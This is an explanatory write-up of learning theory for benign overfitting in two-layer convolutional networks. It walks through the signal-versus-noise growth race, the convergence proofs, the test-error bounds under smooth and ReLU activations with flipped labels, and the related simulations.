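| Signal coefficients | the largest in each class is at least a positive constant | all are at most about $\sigma_0\lVert\mu\rVert_2$ |
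| Noise coefficients | all are at most about $\sigma_0\sigma_p\sqrt d$ | for every example, some filter of its class has one above a positive constant |
| Training loss | at most $\epsilon$ | at most $\epsilon$ |
| Test loss | at most $6\epsilon+e^{-n^2}$ | $\Theta(1)$ |

"Large" means above a power of the logarithms of the problem's parameters, including $1/\epsilon$, and "small" means below the inverse of such a factor.

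Cao and colleagues call the left column benign overfitting, but it is a mild case. All labels are correct, so the network can fit every example through the signal and memorises almost nothing. If some labels were wrong, the network could fit them only by memorising.

### Stage 1: a race from small initial weights

The update rules are coupled through the loss derivatives, but this hardly matters early in training. Every loss derivative starts near $-1/2$, and as long as no coefficient exceeds a constant such as 2, the derivatives stay between two negative constants. One can then treat them as fixed and ignore the coupling.

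Let $a_t$ be the largest inner product of a class $+1$ filter with $\mu$ at step $t$, and $b_t$ the largest inner product of such a filter with the noise vector of one particular positive example. The slope of the activation is $qz^{q-1}$ for positive $z$. About half of the examples push $a_t$ upwards, while only one example pushes $b_t$. If we ignore the small cross terms between noise vectors, the update rules become

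$$a_{t+1}\approx a_t+\frac{\eta q\|\mu\|_2^2}{4m}\,a_t^{\,q-1},\qquad b_{t+1}\approx b_t+\frac{\eta q\,\sigma_p^2d}{2nm}\,b_t^{\,q-1}.$$

Both have the form $x_{t+1}=x_t+Kx_t^{q-1}$. Each step adds at least $Kx_0^{q-1}$, so $x$ needs at most about $1/(Kx_0^{q-2})$ steps to double. The second doubling starts from $2x_0$, so its bound is smaller by a factor of $2^{q-2}$. For $q=3$, each doubling therefore takes about half as long as the one before, and all of them together take about twice as long as the first. The inner product stays close to its starting value for most of this time, then grows rapidly. The time until it reaches a constant size, which we call its take-off time, is of order $1/(Kx_0^{q-2})$.

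Allen-Zhu and Li had already proved a lemma comparing two sequences of this kind in *Towards Understanding Ensemble, Knowledge Distillation and Self-Distillation in Deep Learning*. They call it a tensor power method bound, after an algorithm whose iterates grow similarly. *Gradient Descent Robustly Learns the Intrinsic Dimension of Data* (2025) uses lemmas of the same type.

The starting values come from the random initialisation. Up to logarithms, the largest inner product over $m$ random filters is $\sigma_0\|\mu\|_2$ for the signal and $\sigma_0\sigma_p\sqrt d$ for a noise vector. Inserting these and dropping constants gives

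$$T_{\text{signal}}\approx\frac{m}{\eta\,\sigma_0^{q-2}\,\|\mu\|_2^{q}},\qquad T_{\text{noise}}\approx\frac{nm}{\eta\,\sigma_0^{q-2}\,(\sigma_p\sqrt d)^{q}},\qquad \frac{T_{\text{noise}}}{T_{\text{signal}}}\approx n\,\mathrm{SNR}^q .$$

The signal gains the factor $n$ because it appears in every example. Two of the $q$ powers of $\mathrm{SNR}$ come from the gradient step, which changes an inner product in proportion to the squared length of the vector. The other $q-2$ come from the starting values, because a longer vector begins with a larger inner product, where the activation has a steeper slope.

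Suppose $n=1{,}000$ and $q=3$. At an SNR of 0.2, the ratio is $1{,}000\times0.008=8$, so the signal takes off eight times sooner than the noise. At an SNR of 0.05, the ratio is $1{,}000\times0.000125=0.125$, so the noise takes off eight times sooner than the signal. The two times are equal at an SNR of 0.1. More data can compensate for a weak signal, but at an SNR of 0.05 it would take about 8,000 examples to make the two times equal.

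The slower inner product also grows little before the faster one takes off. For $q=3$ and small steps, the growth law has the approximate solution $x_t=x_0/(1-t/T)$, where $T=1/(Kx_0)$ is the take-off time. If one inner product takes off at time $T$ and the other would need $8T$, the slower one has grown by a factor of only $1/(1-\tfrac18)\approx 1.14$ by time $T$.

This requires $q>2$. When $q=2$, the growth rate no longer depends on the starting value. Ordinary ReLU has the same slope for all positive inputs, so Kou and colleagues needed another argument.

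The rigorous proof uses cruder estimates. When the signal grows faster, Cao and colleagues bound each step of the noise coefficients by the largest step possible while those coefficients are below half of $\sigma_0\sigma_p\sqrt d$. This bound keeps the noise coefficients from exceeding that level before a time of order $T_{\text{noise}}$. For the signal, they use only the initial growth rate, which guarantees exponential growth but overestimates the time the signal needs to become large by a factor of about $\log(6/(\sigma_0\|\mu\|_2))$. If $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^q$ is large enough to outweigh the logarithmic factors, some filter in each class reaches a signal coefficient of 2 while every noise coefficient is still tiny. When the noise grows faster, the same argument applies with signal and noise exchanged, but it has to hold for each of the $n$ examples separately.

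Ding, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Private Learning From Feature Perspective*, use the same network for privacy-preserving training. Their condition for learning the signal also requires $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^q$ to be large, along with a second quantity that depends on the privacy level.

### The logarithmic bound on all coefficients

The bound $\alpha=4\log T^*$ keeps the cross terms small for up to $T^*$ training steps. It comes from estimating how much more a coefficient can grow once it is large.

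Take a noise coefficient $\rho_i$ that has just passed $\alpha/2$. The last step before that, which may overshoot, adds at most $\alpha/4$ because the learning rate is small. From then on the filter's inner product with $\xi_i$ is at least $\alpha/4=\log T^*$, since the starting value and the cross terms are much smaller than the coefficient. The network therefore fits example $i$ with great confidence. According to the proof, the loss derivative is now at most about

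$$e^{-(\alpha/4)^q}=e^{-(\log T^*)^q}\le\frac{1}{T^*}$$

in size. There are at most $T^*$ steps left, so all later updates together add no more than another $\alpha/4$, and the coefficient never exceeds $\alpha$. The same reasoning works for the signal coefficients, and the negative noise coefficients stay small anyway.

The published proof of this step omits a factor of $1/m$. The network averages over $m$ filters, so one filter with an inner product of $\alpha/4$ guarantees an output of only $(\alpha/4)^q/m$. The error looks repairable, because a bound of order $(m\log T^*)^{1/q}$ would still make the loss derivative small enough. This should change the powers of $m$ in the conditions but not the threshold. *Towards Understanding Generalization in DP-GD* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the larger bound $4m\log T^*$. Its activation is a power function with exponent $q\ge3$ for small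 inputs and linear for large ones, so the output grows more slowly with the inner product. For $q=3$ it requires $d$ to be of order $m^6n^4$ instead of $m^4n^4$.

### Stage 2: from a learned signal to a small training loss

The training loss may have barely moved by the end of stage 1. If one filter per class has an inner product of 2 with its signal patch and the other filters are still small, then with $q=3$ and $m=100$ the output is $8/100$. The loss is about 0.65, compared with 0.69 at the start. Most of the fitting happens after stage 1, when the loss derivatives do change.

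To prove that the loss falls, Cao and colleagues measure the distance from the weights to a fixed reference point $W^*$. In the signal case its filters are

$$w_{j,r}^*=w_{j,r}^{(0)}+2qm\log(2q/\epsilon)\,\frac{j\mu}{\|\mu\|_2^2},$$

so $W^*$ is a network that has learned the signal very strongly and memorised nothing. Training does not have to reach it. The proof only needs to show that the weights move towards $W^*$ whenever the loss is not yet small. One gradient step changes the squared distance by

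$$\|W^{(t+1)}-W^*\|_F^2-\|W^{(t)}-W^*\|_F^2=-2\eta\,\langle\nabla L_S(W^{(t)}),W^{(t)}-W^*\rangle+\eta^2\|\nabla L_S(W^{(t)})\|_F^2 .$$

If the loss were convex in the weights, the inner product on the right would be at least $L_S(W^{(t)})-L_S(W^*)$, and the distance would shrink until the loss was close to $L_S(W^*)$. The proof takes three steps to obtain a similar inequality without convexity in the weights.

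**Homogeneity.** Multiplying all the weights by $c>0$ multiplies the output by $c^q$. Differentiating with respect to $c$ at $c=1$ gives

$$\langle\nabla f(W,x),W\rangle=q\,f(W,x).$$

With $z_i=y_if(W^{(t)},x_i)$, the inner product therefore equals

$$\langle\nabla L_S(W^{(t)}),W^{(t)}-W^*\rangle=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\ell'(z_i)\Big[q z_i-y_i\langle\nabla f(W^{(t)},x_i),W^*\rangle\Big].$$

After stage 1, every example has some filter of its class whose inner product with the signal patch is at least 1, and the activation's slope is at least $q$ at that value. Because the factor $m$ in $W^*$ cancels the $1/m$ in the network, this filter alone makes $y_i\langle\nabla f(W^{(t)},x_i),W^*\rangle$ at least $q\log(2q/\epsilon)$, even after subtracting the small contributions from the initial weights. Signal coefficients never decrease, so the bound holds throughout stage 2.

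**Convexity in the output.** Write $z^*=\log(2q/\epsilon)$. The loss derivative is negative, so the sum above is at least $\frac qn\sum_i\ell'(z_i)(z_i-z^*)$. The logistic loss is convex in $z$, which gives $\ell'(z_i)(z_i-z^*)\ge\ell(z_i)-\ell(z^*)$, and $\ell(z^*)$ is at most $e^{-z^*}=\epsilon/(2q)$. Together,

$$\langle\nabla L_S(W^{(t)}),W^{(t)}-W^*\rangle\ \ge\ q\,L_S(W^{(t)})-\frac{\epsilon}{2}.$$

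The squared gradient is at most a constant times the larger of $\|\mu\|_2^2$ and $\sigma_p^2d$, times the loss. With the required learning rate, the term $\eta^2\|\nabla L_S\|_F^2$ is therefore at most $\eta L_S$. This leaves

$$\|W^{(t)}-W^*\|_F^2-\|W^{(t+1)}-W^*\|_F^2\ \ge\ (2q-1)\,\eta\,L_S(W^{(t)})-\eta\epsilon .$$

If we add this up over $N$ steps from the end of stage 1, all the intermediate distances on the left cancel. With $D$ for the distance to $W^*$ at the start of stage 2,

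$$\frac1N\sum_{t}L_S(W^{(t)})\ \le\ \frac{D^2}{(2q-1)\,\eta N}+\frac{\epsilon}{2q-1}.$$

After about $N=D^2/(2\eta\epsilon)$ steps, the right-hand side is $3\epsilon/(2q-1)$, which is below $\epsilon$ because $q>2$, so at least one of these steps has a loss below $\epsilon$. Since $D$ is at most about $m^{3/2}/\|\mu\|_2$, stage 2 takes on the order of $m^3/(\eta\epsilon\|\mu\|_2^2)$ steps, up to logarithmic factors.

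Cao and colleagues adapted this argument from *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2019). Ji and Telgarsky studied two-layer ReLU networks, whose output is proportional to the size of the weights ($q=1$), and relied on the margin with which the limiting tangent kernel separates the classes. Cao and colleagues replace this margin with the coefficient that grew rapidly in stage 1, so the weights can move far from their initial values.

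Stage 1 is necessary because the rest of the argument works only once a filter has moved away from zero. If all weights are zero, every slope is zero and the gradient vanishes, although the loss is still 0.69. Close to that point, the gradient hardly points towards $W^*$.

When noise memorisation dominates signal learning, the same proof works with a different reference point $W^*$, in which each filter contains the noise vectors of all the examples in its class instead of $\mu$. The convergence argument applies whether the network learns the signal or memorises the noise, so it guarantees a small training loss on both sides of the threshold.

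### Why the gap survives stage 2

The noise coefficients stay smaller than the signal throughout Stage 2, even though the stage can be long. The size of each example's loss derivative is at most its loss, so the sum of the training losses over all steps limits how much the noise coefficients can grow. The telescoping sum bounds this total loss by order $D^2/\eta$, which depends on $\epsilon$ only through logarithms. A smaller target $\epsilon$ requires more steps, but each changes the noise coefficients less.

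Let $\beta$ be the largest size that the noise coefficients can have at the end of stage 1, about $\sigma_0\sigma_p\sqrt d/2$. Inserting the bound on the total loss into the update rule shows that stage 2 adds at most about

$$m^2\,\mathrm{SNR}^{-2}\,\beta^{\,q-1}\ \le\ \big(m^2n^{2/q}\beta^{\,q-2}\big)\,\beta$$

to any of them. The inequality uses the assumption that $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^q$ is large. The upper limit on $\sigma_0$ makes the bracket less than 1, so the noise coefficients at most double. The corresponding calculation for the other regime shows that the signal coefficients stay of order $\sigma_0\|\mu\|_2$ when the network memorises the noise.

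### From the coefficients to the test loss

In the signal regime, a new example and a training example of the same class have identical signal patches, so the network's outputs on them can differ only through the noise patches. A filter's response to the new noise vector $\xi$ is Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma_p$ times the length of the filter without its signal part. This length is still about $\sigma_0\sqrt d$, its value at initialisation, because the noise coefficients are so small.

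The standard deviation is therefore about $\sigma_0\sigma_p\sqrt d$, which for $q=3$ is at most about $1/(m^2n)$. With $m=10$ and $n=100$, a response of $1/2$ would be thousands of standard deviations from zero. If no filter responds that strongly to either noise patch, the two outputs differ by at most 1. This can raise the loss by a factor of at most $2e\approx5.4$, and averaging over the two classes gives the term $6\epsilon$. Stronger responses are rare and contribute at most $e^{-n^2}$. When $\|\mu\|_2$ is constant and $\sigma_p$ is of order $1/\sqrt d$, standard bounds that do not follow the training process would give a gap between training and test loss of order $1/\sqrt n$, up to logarithmic factors.

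In the noise regime, the trained filters respond weakly to both patches of a new example. With probability at least one half, the output lies between $-1$ and $1$, which makes the loss at least $\log(1+e^{-1})\approx0.31$. The test loss is therefore at least 0.1 throughout training.

A classifier that is always right but never confident can have a test loss of 0.6, so a high test loss does not by itself mean wrong predictions. One would expect many errors here, because a filter's response to a new noise vector is independent of the label and usually stronger than its response to the signal, but the theorem of Cao and colleagues covers only the loss. Shi and colleagues partly closed this gap by proving that the test error is at least 0.11 from a certain step onwards, provided that $\sigma_0$ is also at most of order $1/(m\|\mu\|_2\sqrt d)$. This extra condition, which they regard as technical,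 is restrictive because, combined with their lower limit on $\sigma_0$, it can hold only if the SNR is below about $1/(nm)$. For $n=1{,}000$ that is under 0.001, far below the break-even point of 0.1.

### What the proof requires and what it leaves open

The required dimension is very large. For $q=3$ and $n=1{,}000$, the factor $n^4$ alone is $10^{12}$, while a colour photograph of a million pixels has three million numbers. The condition relaxes to $m^2n^4$ for $q\ge4$, but becomes much stricter as $q$ approaches 2 and is already $m^8n^6$ at $q=2.5$. These powers come from the two limits on $\sigma_0$, the upper of which ensures that the gap survives stage 2. The dimension condition is sufficient, and the proof gives no reason to think that training would behave differently in a somewhat lower dimension.

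The proof guarantees that the training loss is below $\epsilon$ at some step within the training period, but not necessarily at the last one, because it bounds the average loss and doesn't show that the loss falls from one step to the next. In practice this matters little, since one can monitor the training loss and stop once it is below $\epsilon$. In the signal regime, the test bound holds at any step in the period at which the training loss is at most 1, with the current training loss in place of $\epsilon$.

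Neither theorem covers a band of values of $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^q$ around 1. Cao and colleagues describe this band as slim, which is true asymptotically because its width is only a power of logarithms, but it is wide once the constants are included. For $q=3$, the proof of the signal theorem requires $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^3$ to exceed 4,096 times several logarithmic factors, and the noise theorem requires $1/(n\,\mathrm{SNR}^3)$ to exceed about 213 times such factors. The examples with ratios of 8 and 0.125 therefore both lie inside the band. The growth laws predict whether signal or noise dominates in these examples, but the theorems do not guarantee it.

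## ReLU networks trained on partly wrong labels

The theorems of Cao and colleagues cover only correct labels, which a network can fit without memorising. Kou and colleagues proved that a network can also generalise while it memorises. Their network uses ordinary ReLU, and they flip each label with probability $p$ before training starts.

Let $\hat y_i$ be the true label of example $i$ and $y_i$ the label used in training. The signal patch is $\hat y_i\mu$. If the training label is flipped, the signal patch points to the class opposite $y_i$, so the network has to memorise the example to fit its label. Test labels are flipped at the same rate $p$ as training labels, so $p$ is the lowest possible test error. Overfitting is benign here if the network fits all the training labels, including the wrong ones, and its test error is still close to $p$.

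### Two steps of the earlier proof that fail

With a smooth activation, the slope grows with the inner product, so filters with larger initial inner products grow faster. For $q=3$, a filter that starts at 0.2 initially grows four times as fast as one that starts at 0.1. This allowed Cao and colleagues to track just the leading filter of each class. ReLU has slope 1 for every positive input, so both filters grow at the same speed, and the initial difference of 0.1 soon becomes negligible relative to their size. Because no filter dominates the others, a proof has to track all of them.

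Flipped labels cause a separate problem, because they push the signal coefficient backwards. Its update rule is now

$$\gamma_{j,r}^{(t+1)}=\gamma_{j,r}^{(t)}+\frac{\eta\|\mu\|_2^2}{nm}\Big[\sum_{i\,\text{correct}}|\ell_i'^{(t)}|\,\sigma'\big(\langle w_{j,r}^{(t)},\hat y_i\mu\rangle\big)-\sum_{i\,\text{flipped}}|\ell_i'^{(t)}|\,\sigma'\big(\langle w_{j,r}^{(t)},\hat y_i\mu\rangle\big)\Big].$$

A filter with a positive inner product with $\mu$ responds to the signal patches of the examples whose true label is $+1$. Suppose there are ten such examples, one with a flipped label. At the start, every loss derivative is about $1/2$ in size, so the bracket is about $4.5-0.5=4$ and $\gamma$ grows. But if the network came to fit the nine correctly labelled examples well, with derivatives of size 0.05, and confidently predicted the opposite of the flipped label, with a derivative of size 0.95, the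 bracket would be $0.45-0.95=-0.5$ and the network would start to unlearn the signal. To rule this out, one has to show that no loss derivative becomes much larger than the others.

### Signal and memorised noise grow in a fixed proportion

Early in training, when all loss derivatives are about $1/2$ in size, a short calculation gives the speed of both kinds of coefficient. A filter with a positive inner product with $\mu$ responds to the signal patches with true label $+1$, and a filter with a negative one responds to those with true label $-1$. Either way, about half of the examples contribute to $\gamma$, and flipped labels cancel part of their effect. Each step therefore adds about

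$$\frac{\eta\|\mu\|_2^2}{nm}\cdot\frac n2\,(1-2p)\cdot\frac12=\frac{\eta(1-2p)\|\mu\|_2^2}{4m}.$$

With ReLU, this speed does not depend on how far the inner product is from zero. A filter whose inner product starts on the wrong side of zero therefore crosses over and keeps learning the signal, which it could not do with the smooth activation.

A random filter starts with a positive inner product with about half of the noise vectors. About $n/4$ of the examples are therefore in its own class and also activate it through their noise. Each of their noise coefficients grows by about $\eta\sigma_p^2d/(2nm)$ per step, which makes $\eta\sigma_p^2d/(8m)$ in total. If we divide one speed by the other, the learning rate and the number of filters drop out:

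$$\frac{\gamma_{j,r}}{\sum_i\rho_{j,r,i}}\approx 2(1-2p)\,\frac{\|\mu\|_2^2}{\sigma_p^2d}=2(1-2p)\,\mathrm{SNR}^2 .$$

Here the sum runs over the examples of the filter's own class. Every filter learns some signal and memorises some noise, always in about the same proportion, whereas in the smooth case the two compete.

For this to hold throughout training, the filters must remain active on the noise they started with. Take a filter whose class matches $y_i$ and whose inner product with $\xi_i$ is positive. Let $B$ be the largest ratio between the loss derivatives of any two examples. In one step, three things change the inner product:

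- The example's own noise vector raises it by at least $\frac{\eta}{nm}|\ell_i'|\cdot\frac12\sigma_p^2d$.
- Overlaps with the other noise vectors lower it by at most $\frac{\eta}{nm}|\ell_i'|\cdot 2nB\sigma_p^2\sqrt{d\log(6n^2/\delta)}$.
- Overlaps between $\xi_i$ and the signal patches lower it by at most $\frac{\eta}{nm}|\ell_i'|\cdot nB\sigma_p\|\mu\|_2\sqrt{2\log(6n/\delta)}$.

If $B$ is a constant and the dimension is well above both $n^2$ and $n\|\mu\|_2/\sigma_p$, up to logarithmic factors, the increase outweighs both decreases, so the inner product rises at every step and the filter stays active on that example.

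With high probability, at least 40% of the filters of the matching class are active on each noise vector at the start, and each filter is active on at least $n/8$ examples of its own class. Neither number can fall later. The increments of $\gamma$ and of the summed noise coefficients therefore stay in a ratio of order $\mathrm{SNR}^2$, and so do the totals. Kou and colleagues call this the time-invariant coefficient ratio:

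$$\gamma_{j,r}^{(t)}=\Theta\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|_2^2}{\sigma_p^2d}\right)\sum_{i:\,y_i=j}\rho_{j,r,i}^{(t)}\qquad\text{for every filter and every step.}$$

### Why no example falls far behind

The argument so far assumes that $B$ is a constant, which is true because training corrects imbalances between examples. An example that the network fits less well than the others has a larger loss derivative, so its noise coefficients grow faster until it catches up. Chatterji and Long had used a bound on the ratio of losses for linear classifiers, but the extension to networks with smooth activations relied on that smoothness. For ReLU networks, Kou and colleagues used the noise coefficients instead.

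Let $z_i=y_if(W,x_i)$ be the margin of example $i$, and let $A_i$ be the average of its noise coefficients over the $m$ filters of class $y_i$. (The published proof writes sums over the filters, but its numbers are right only for averages.) The network fits its examples almost entirely through their noise, so $A_i$ nearly determines the margin. Adding up the errors from the signal patches, the filters of the other class and the overlaps between noise vectors gives

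$$\big|(z_i-z_k)-(A_i-A_k)\big|\le 1.75 .$$

If $A_i > A_k$ for examples $i$ and $k$, the difference $A_i-A_k$ never exceeds 3.25. The proof has two cases.

**The lead is at most 2.92**, which is 90% of the limit. The learning rate is small enough that one step adds at most 0.32, so the lead is still at most 3.25 afterwards.

When the lead is above 2.92, the margin $z_i$ of example $i$ is at least 1.17 larger than that of example $k$, so example $i$ has a smaller loss derivative. Kou and colleagues bound the ratio of the two derivatives by $e^{-1.17}\approx0.31$. That bound is accurate only for large margins, but $z_i$ is at least about 2.3 here, so the ratio is still below 0.38. Example $i$ may have up to 2.5 times as many active filters, because all $m$ filters can be active on it while as few as $0.4m$ are active on example $k$. Since $2.5\times0.38=0.95$ is below 1 and the noise vectors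 have nearly equal lengths, the coefficients of example $k$ grow faster and the lead shrinks.

Margins therefore differ by at most $3.25+1.75=5$, and loss derivatives by a factor of at most $e^5\approx148$. This bound relies on the filters staying active, which in turn relies on the bound, so the proof establishes both together by induction over the training steps.

The signal coefficient now grows at every step if the correct labels outnumber the flipped ones by more than 148 to 1. The proof requires $p<1/[2(1+e^5)]$, about 0.3%, to allow for random variation in the number of flipped labels. It also requires $n\ge 8(1+e^5)^2\log(8/\delta)$, which is about 780,000 examples for a failure probability of $\delta=0.1$. The theorem gives only "a sufficiently large constant" in place of these numbers.

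The worst-case factor of 148 is probably far too pessimistic. Late in training all margins grow at about the same rate, which requires each loss derivative to be inversely proportional to the number of filters active on that example. This number lies between $0.4m$ and $m$, so the derivatives should differ by a factor of at most about 2.5. With that factor, correct labels would outweigh flipped ones up to a noise rate of nearly 30%. This rough estimate ignores the overlaps, but it suggests that the 0.3% limit comes from the method of proof.

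### The theorem and its threshold

The outcome depends on the quantity

$$Q=\frac{n\|\mu\|_2^4}{\sigma_p^4d}=n\,d\;\mathrm{SNR}^4 .$$

Kou and colleagues mainly require that $d$ exceeds both $n^2$ and $n\|\mu\|_2^2/\sigma_p^2$ by logarithmic factors and a large constant, that $\|\mu\|_2$ is at least about $\sigma_p\sqrt{\log(n/\delta)}$, and that $p$ is below a small constant. The learning rate and the initial weights must also be small. The number of filters $m$ only has to exceed a logarithm of $n$, and unlike in the smooth case, $d$ need not grow as a power of $m$.

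With probability at least $1-\delta$, gradient descent then reaches a training loss of at most $\epsilon$ after about $mn/(\eta\epsilon\sigma_p^2d)$ steps, up to logarithms. At that point:

- If $Q$ is above a constant, the test error is at most $p+\exp(-Q/C)$ for some constant $C$.
- If $Q$ is below a smaller constant, the test error is at least $p+0.1$.

Both bounds also hold at later steps, up to the end of the training period the theorem covers. The two regimes are only a constant factor apart, whereas in the smooth case the undecided range between them also includes logarithmic factors.

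The proof that the training loss falls uses the same two stages as before and again measures the distance to a reference network. It needs only one reference network, whose filters contain the noise vectors of their own class, because the trained ReLU network memorises on both sides of the threshold. The dimension condition keeps $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$, and therefore every signal coefficient, well below 1, while the noise coefficients of all initially active filters reach at least 2. The network fits even the correctly labelled examples through their noise.

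Suppose $n=100$, $d=1{,}000{,}000$, $\sigma_p=1$ and $\|\mu\|_2=30$, so that the SNR is 0.03. A filter's response to the noise of a memorised example is about 1 or more, while its response to the signal is of order $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2=0.09$. The signal therefore hardly matters on the training set. The network has not memorised the noise vector of a new example, so the filter's response to that noise is only about $\sqrt{n/d}=0.01$. The response to the signal is nine times as large, and the network predicts correctly. The square of this ratio, 81, is $Q$. With $\|\mu\|_2=3$, the response to the signal falls to 0.0009, well below the 0.01 from the new noise, and the predictions are close to guesses.

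For the smooth network with $q=3$, the ratio of take-off times on the data with $\|\mu\|_2=30$ is $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^3=0.0027$. The noise would therefore take off about 370 times sooner than the signal and leave the signal coefficients near zero. With ReLU, the noise has no such advantage, so the weak signal keeps growing alongside it and remains in the weights when the network is tested on new examples.

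The ReLU network's predictions are correct but not confident. In the proof, the signal patch contributes at most 0.25 to the margin, so even a correct prediction on a new example typically has a loss of at least about 0.58, compared with 0.69 before training. Cao and colleagues judge networks by test loss, and by that measure this network would fail on both sides of the threshold. Kou and colleagues bound the test error instead.

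### The upper bound on the test error

If a classifier gets the true label of a new example wrong with probability $e$, it disagrees with the possibly flipped label with probability

$$p(1-e)+(1-p)e=p+(1-2p)e ,$$

so it is enough to bound $e$. Take a new example with true label $+1$. The filters of class $-1$ have a negative inner product with $\mu$ and give no output on the signal patch. For the prediction to be wrong, their response to the new noise vector $\xi$ must be at least as large as the response of the class $+1$ filters to the signal:

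$$\sum_{r}\sigma\big(\langle w_{-1,r},\xi\rangle\big)\ \ge\ \sum_{r}\sigma\big(\langle w_{+1,r},\mu\rangle\big).$$

Each term on the right is of order $n\,\mathrm{SNR}^2$. The size of the left side depends on the lengths of the filters. A filter consists mainly of about $n$ nearly perpendicular pieces of memorised noise, each of length about $1/(\sigma_p\sqrt d)$, so its length is about $\sqrt n/(\sigma_p\sqrt d)$. This again gives a typical response of $\sqrt{n/d}$ to new noise.

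The filters of one class have partly memorised the same examples, so their responses to $\xi$ are correlated and may not average out. Gaussian concentration bounds the sum of these responses without requiring them to be independent. If $L$ is the sum of the filters' lengths, moving $\xi$ by some distance changes the sum of the responses by at most $L$ times that distance. The sum therefore exceeds its mean by at least $x$ with probability at most $\exp(-cx^2/(\sigma_p^2L^2))$ for some constant $c$. The mean is $\sigma_pL/\sqrt{2\pi}$, and the signal response is about $\sqrt Q$ times $\sigma_pL$. Once $Q$ is large enough, the signal response is far above the mean, and a wrong prediction has probability at most $\exp(-Q/C)$.

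### The lower bound: a small shift in the noise

Below the threshold one has to show that the new noise often overrides the signal. A large typical response is not enough for this, because the responses of the two classes could cancel. Let

$$g(\xi)=\sum_r\sigma\big(\langle w_{+1,r},\xi\rangle\big)-\sum_r\sigma\big(\langle w_{-1,r},\xi\rangle\big)$$

be the net push of the noise patch towards class $+1$, and let $G$ be the largest push that the signal patch can give in either direction, which is of the order of the summed signal coefficients. If $|g(\xi)|\ge G$, the noise decides the prediction. The true label is independent of the noise, so the prediction is then wrong half of the time. Hence $e$ is at least half the probability that $|g(\xi)|\ge G$.

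To bound this probability, Kou and colleagues shift the noise by a small vector $v$. Suppose class $+1$ has the larger summed signal coefficients. Then $v$ is a small multiple of the sum of all training noise vectors with label $+1$. The filters of class $+1$ have memorised these vectors, so they respond to $v$, while the filters of class $-1$ hardly do. ReLU also satisfies $\sigma(a+b)+\sigma(-a+b)\ge\sigma(a)+\sigma(-a)+b$ for all numbers $a$ and $b$. Applying this to every class $+1$ filter, with $a=\langle w,\xi\rangle$ and $b=\langle w,v\rangle$, gives

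$$\big[g(\xi+v)-g(\xi)\big]+\big[g(-\xi+v)-g(-\xi)\big]\ \ge\ 4G\qquad\text{for every }\xi .$$

If $|g|$ were below $G$ at all four points $\xi$, $-\xi$, $\xi+v$ and $-\xi+v$, the left side would be below $4G$. So by the pigeonhole principle, for every noise vector $\xi$, at least one of the four points has $|g|\ge G$. For random $\xi$, the probabilities that $|g|\ge G$ at each of the four points therefore sum to at least 1, so at least one of these probabilities is 0.25 or more.

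The four probabilities are almost equal, because $\xi$ and $-\xi$ have the same distribution and shifting a Gaussian vector by $v$ changes the probability of any event by at most $\|v\|_2/(2\sigma_p)$. The length of $v$ is of order $\sigma_p\sqrt Q$, so for small enough $Q$ it is at most $0.06\,\sigma_p$, and the shift changes each probability by at most 0.03. The probability that $|g(\xi)|\ge G$ is therefore at least 0.22, and $e$ is at least 0.11. For $p$ below about 4.5%, the test error $p+(1-2p)e$ is at least $p+0.1$.

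This is a stronger kind of result than the lower bound in the smooth case, where Cao and colleagues showed only that the test loss stays high. The argument guarantees an error of at least 0.1, but for very small $Q$ the error is probably close to 50%.

### The simulation

Kou and colleagues also trained the network on artificial data with $n=20$ examples, $m=10$ filters per class, $\sigma_p=1$ and 10% flipped labels, which makes two wrong labels on average. They varied the dimension from 100 to 1,100 and the length of $\mu$ from 1 to 11. Each run took 100 steps of gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.1, which brought the training loss below 0.01, and they estimated the test error on 1,000 new examples. For these settings $Q$ covers five orders of magnitude:

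| Length of $\mu$ | $Q$ at $d=100$ | $Q$ at $d=1{,}100$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 125 | 11 |
| 11 | 2,928 | 266 |

At $\|\mu\|_2=5$ and $d=100$, where $Q=125$, the test error fell to 0.1, the lowest value possible with 10% flipped labels, while the training loss went to zero. At $\|\mu\|_2=1$ and $d=1{,}100$, where $Q$ is about 0.02, the theorem's pattern implies an error of at least 0.2. Kou and colleagues show the errors as a heatmap, with a second version split at 0.2, and take it as support for their theory. Because the theorem's constants are unspecified, the heatmap can test the shape of the boundary but not its position. $Q$ stays constant when the length of $\mu$ grows as $d^{1/4}$, so an elevenfold increase in dimension requires a signal only 1.8 times as long.

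In the run with $\|\mu\|_2=5$ and $d=100$, the difference between the largest and smallest margins stayed below 6 throughout, close to the bound of 5 in the proof.

None of these runs meets the conditions of the theorem. At $d=100$ and $\|\mu\|_2=5$, both $n^2=400$ and $n\|\mu\|_2^2=500$ exceed the dimension. With the logarithmic factors included and the unknown constant set to 1, the theorem would require a dimension of about 45,000 for 20 examples. The noise rate of 10% is also about thirty times the limit in the proof. The simulation is evidence that benign overfitting also occurs well outside the range of the proof.

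### A parallel proof for leaky ReLU

Frei, Chatterji and Bartlett (2022), in *Benign Overfitting without Linearity*, had already proved a similar upper bound without the signal-noise decomposition. They study a fully connected two-layer network with a smoothed leaky ReLU, whose slope always lies between a positive constant and 1. Each input is a single vector, $\hat y\mu$ plus noise, and an adversary may choose which labels to corrupt, as long as the fraction $p$ is below a small constant. With noise of unit scale, the test error is at most

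$$p+2\exp\!\left(-\frac{n\|\mu\|_2^4}{Cd}\right),$$

so the same quantity $Q$ appears in the exponent. Their proof also shows that the losses of any two examples stay within a constant factor, which keeps the wrong labels from dominating. A leaky filter responds to every input, so no filter can switch off and they do not need to track which ones are active. In return, the argument requires an activation that is smooth and strictly increasing, and ReLU is neither.

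| | Frei and colleagues | Kou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Activation | smoothed leaky ReLU | ReLU |
| Wrong labels | chosen by an adversary | flipped at random |
| Number of filters | any | at least of order $\log n$ |
| Steps to reach training loss $\epsilon$ | of order $1/\epsilon^2$ | of order $1/\epsilon$ |
| Lower bound for the trained network | none | $p+0.1$ below the threshold |

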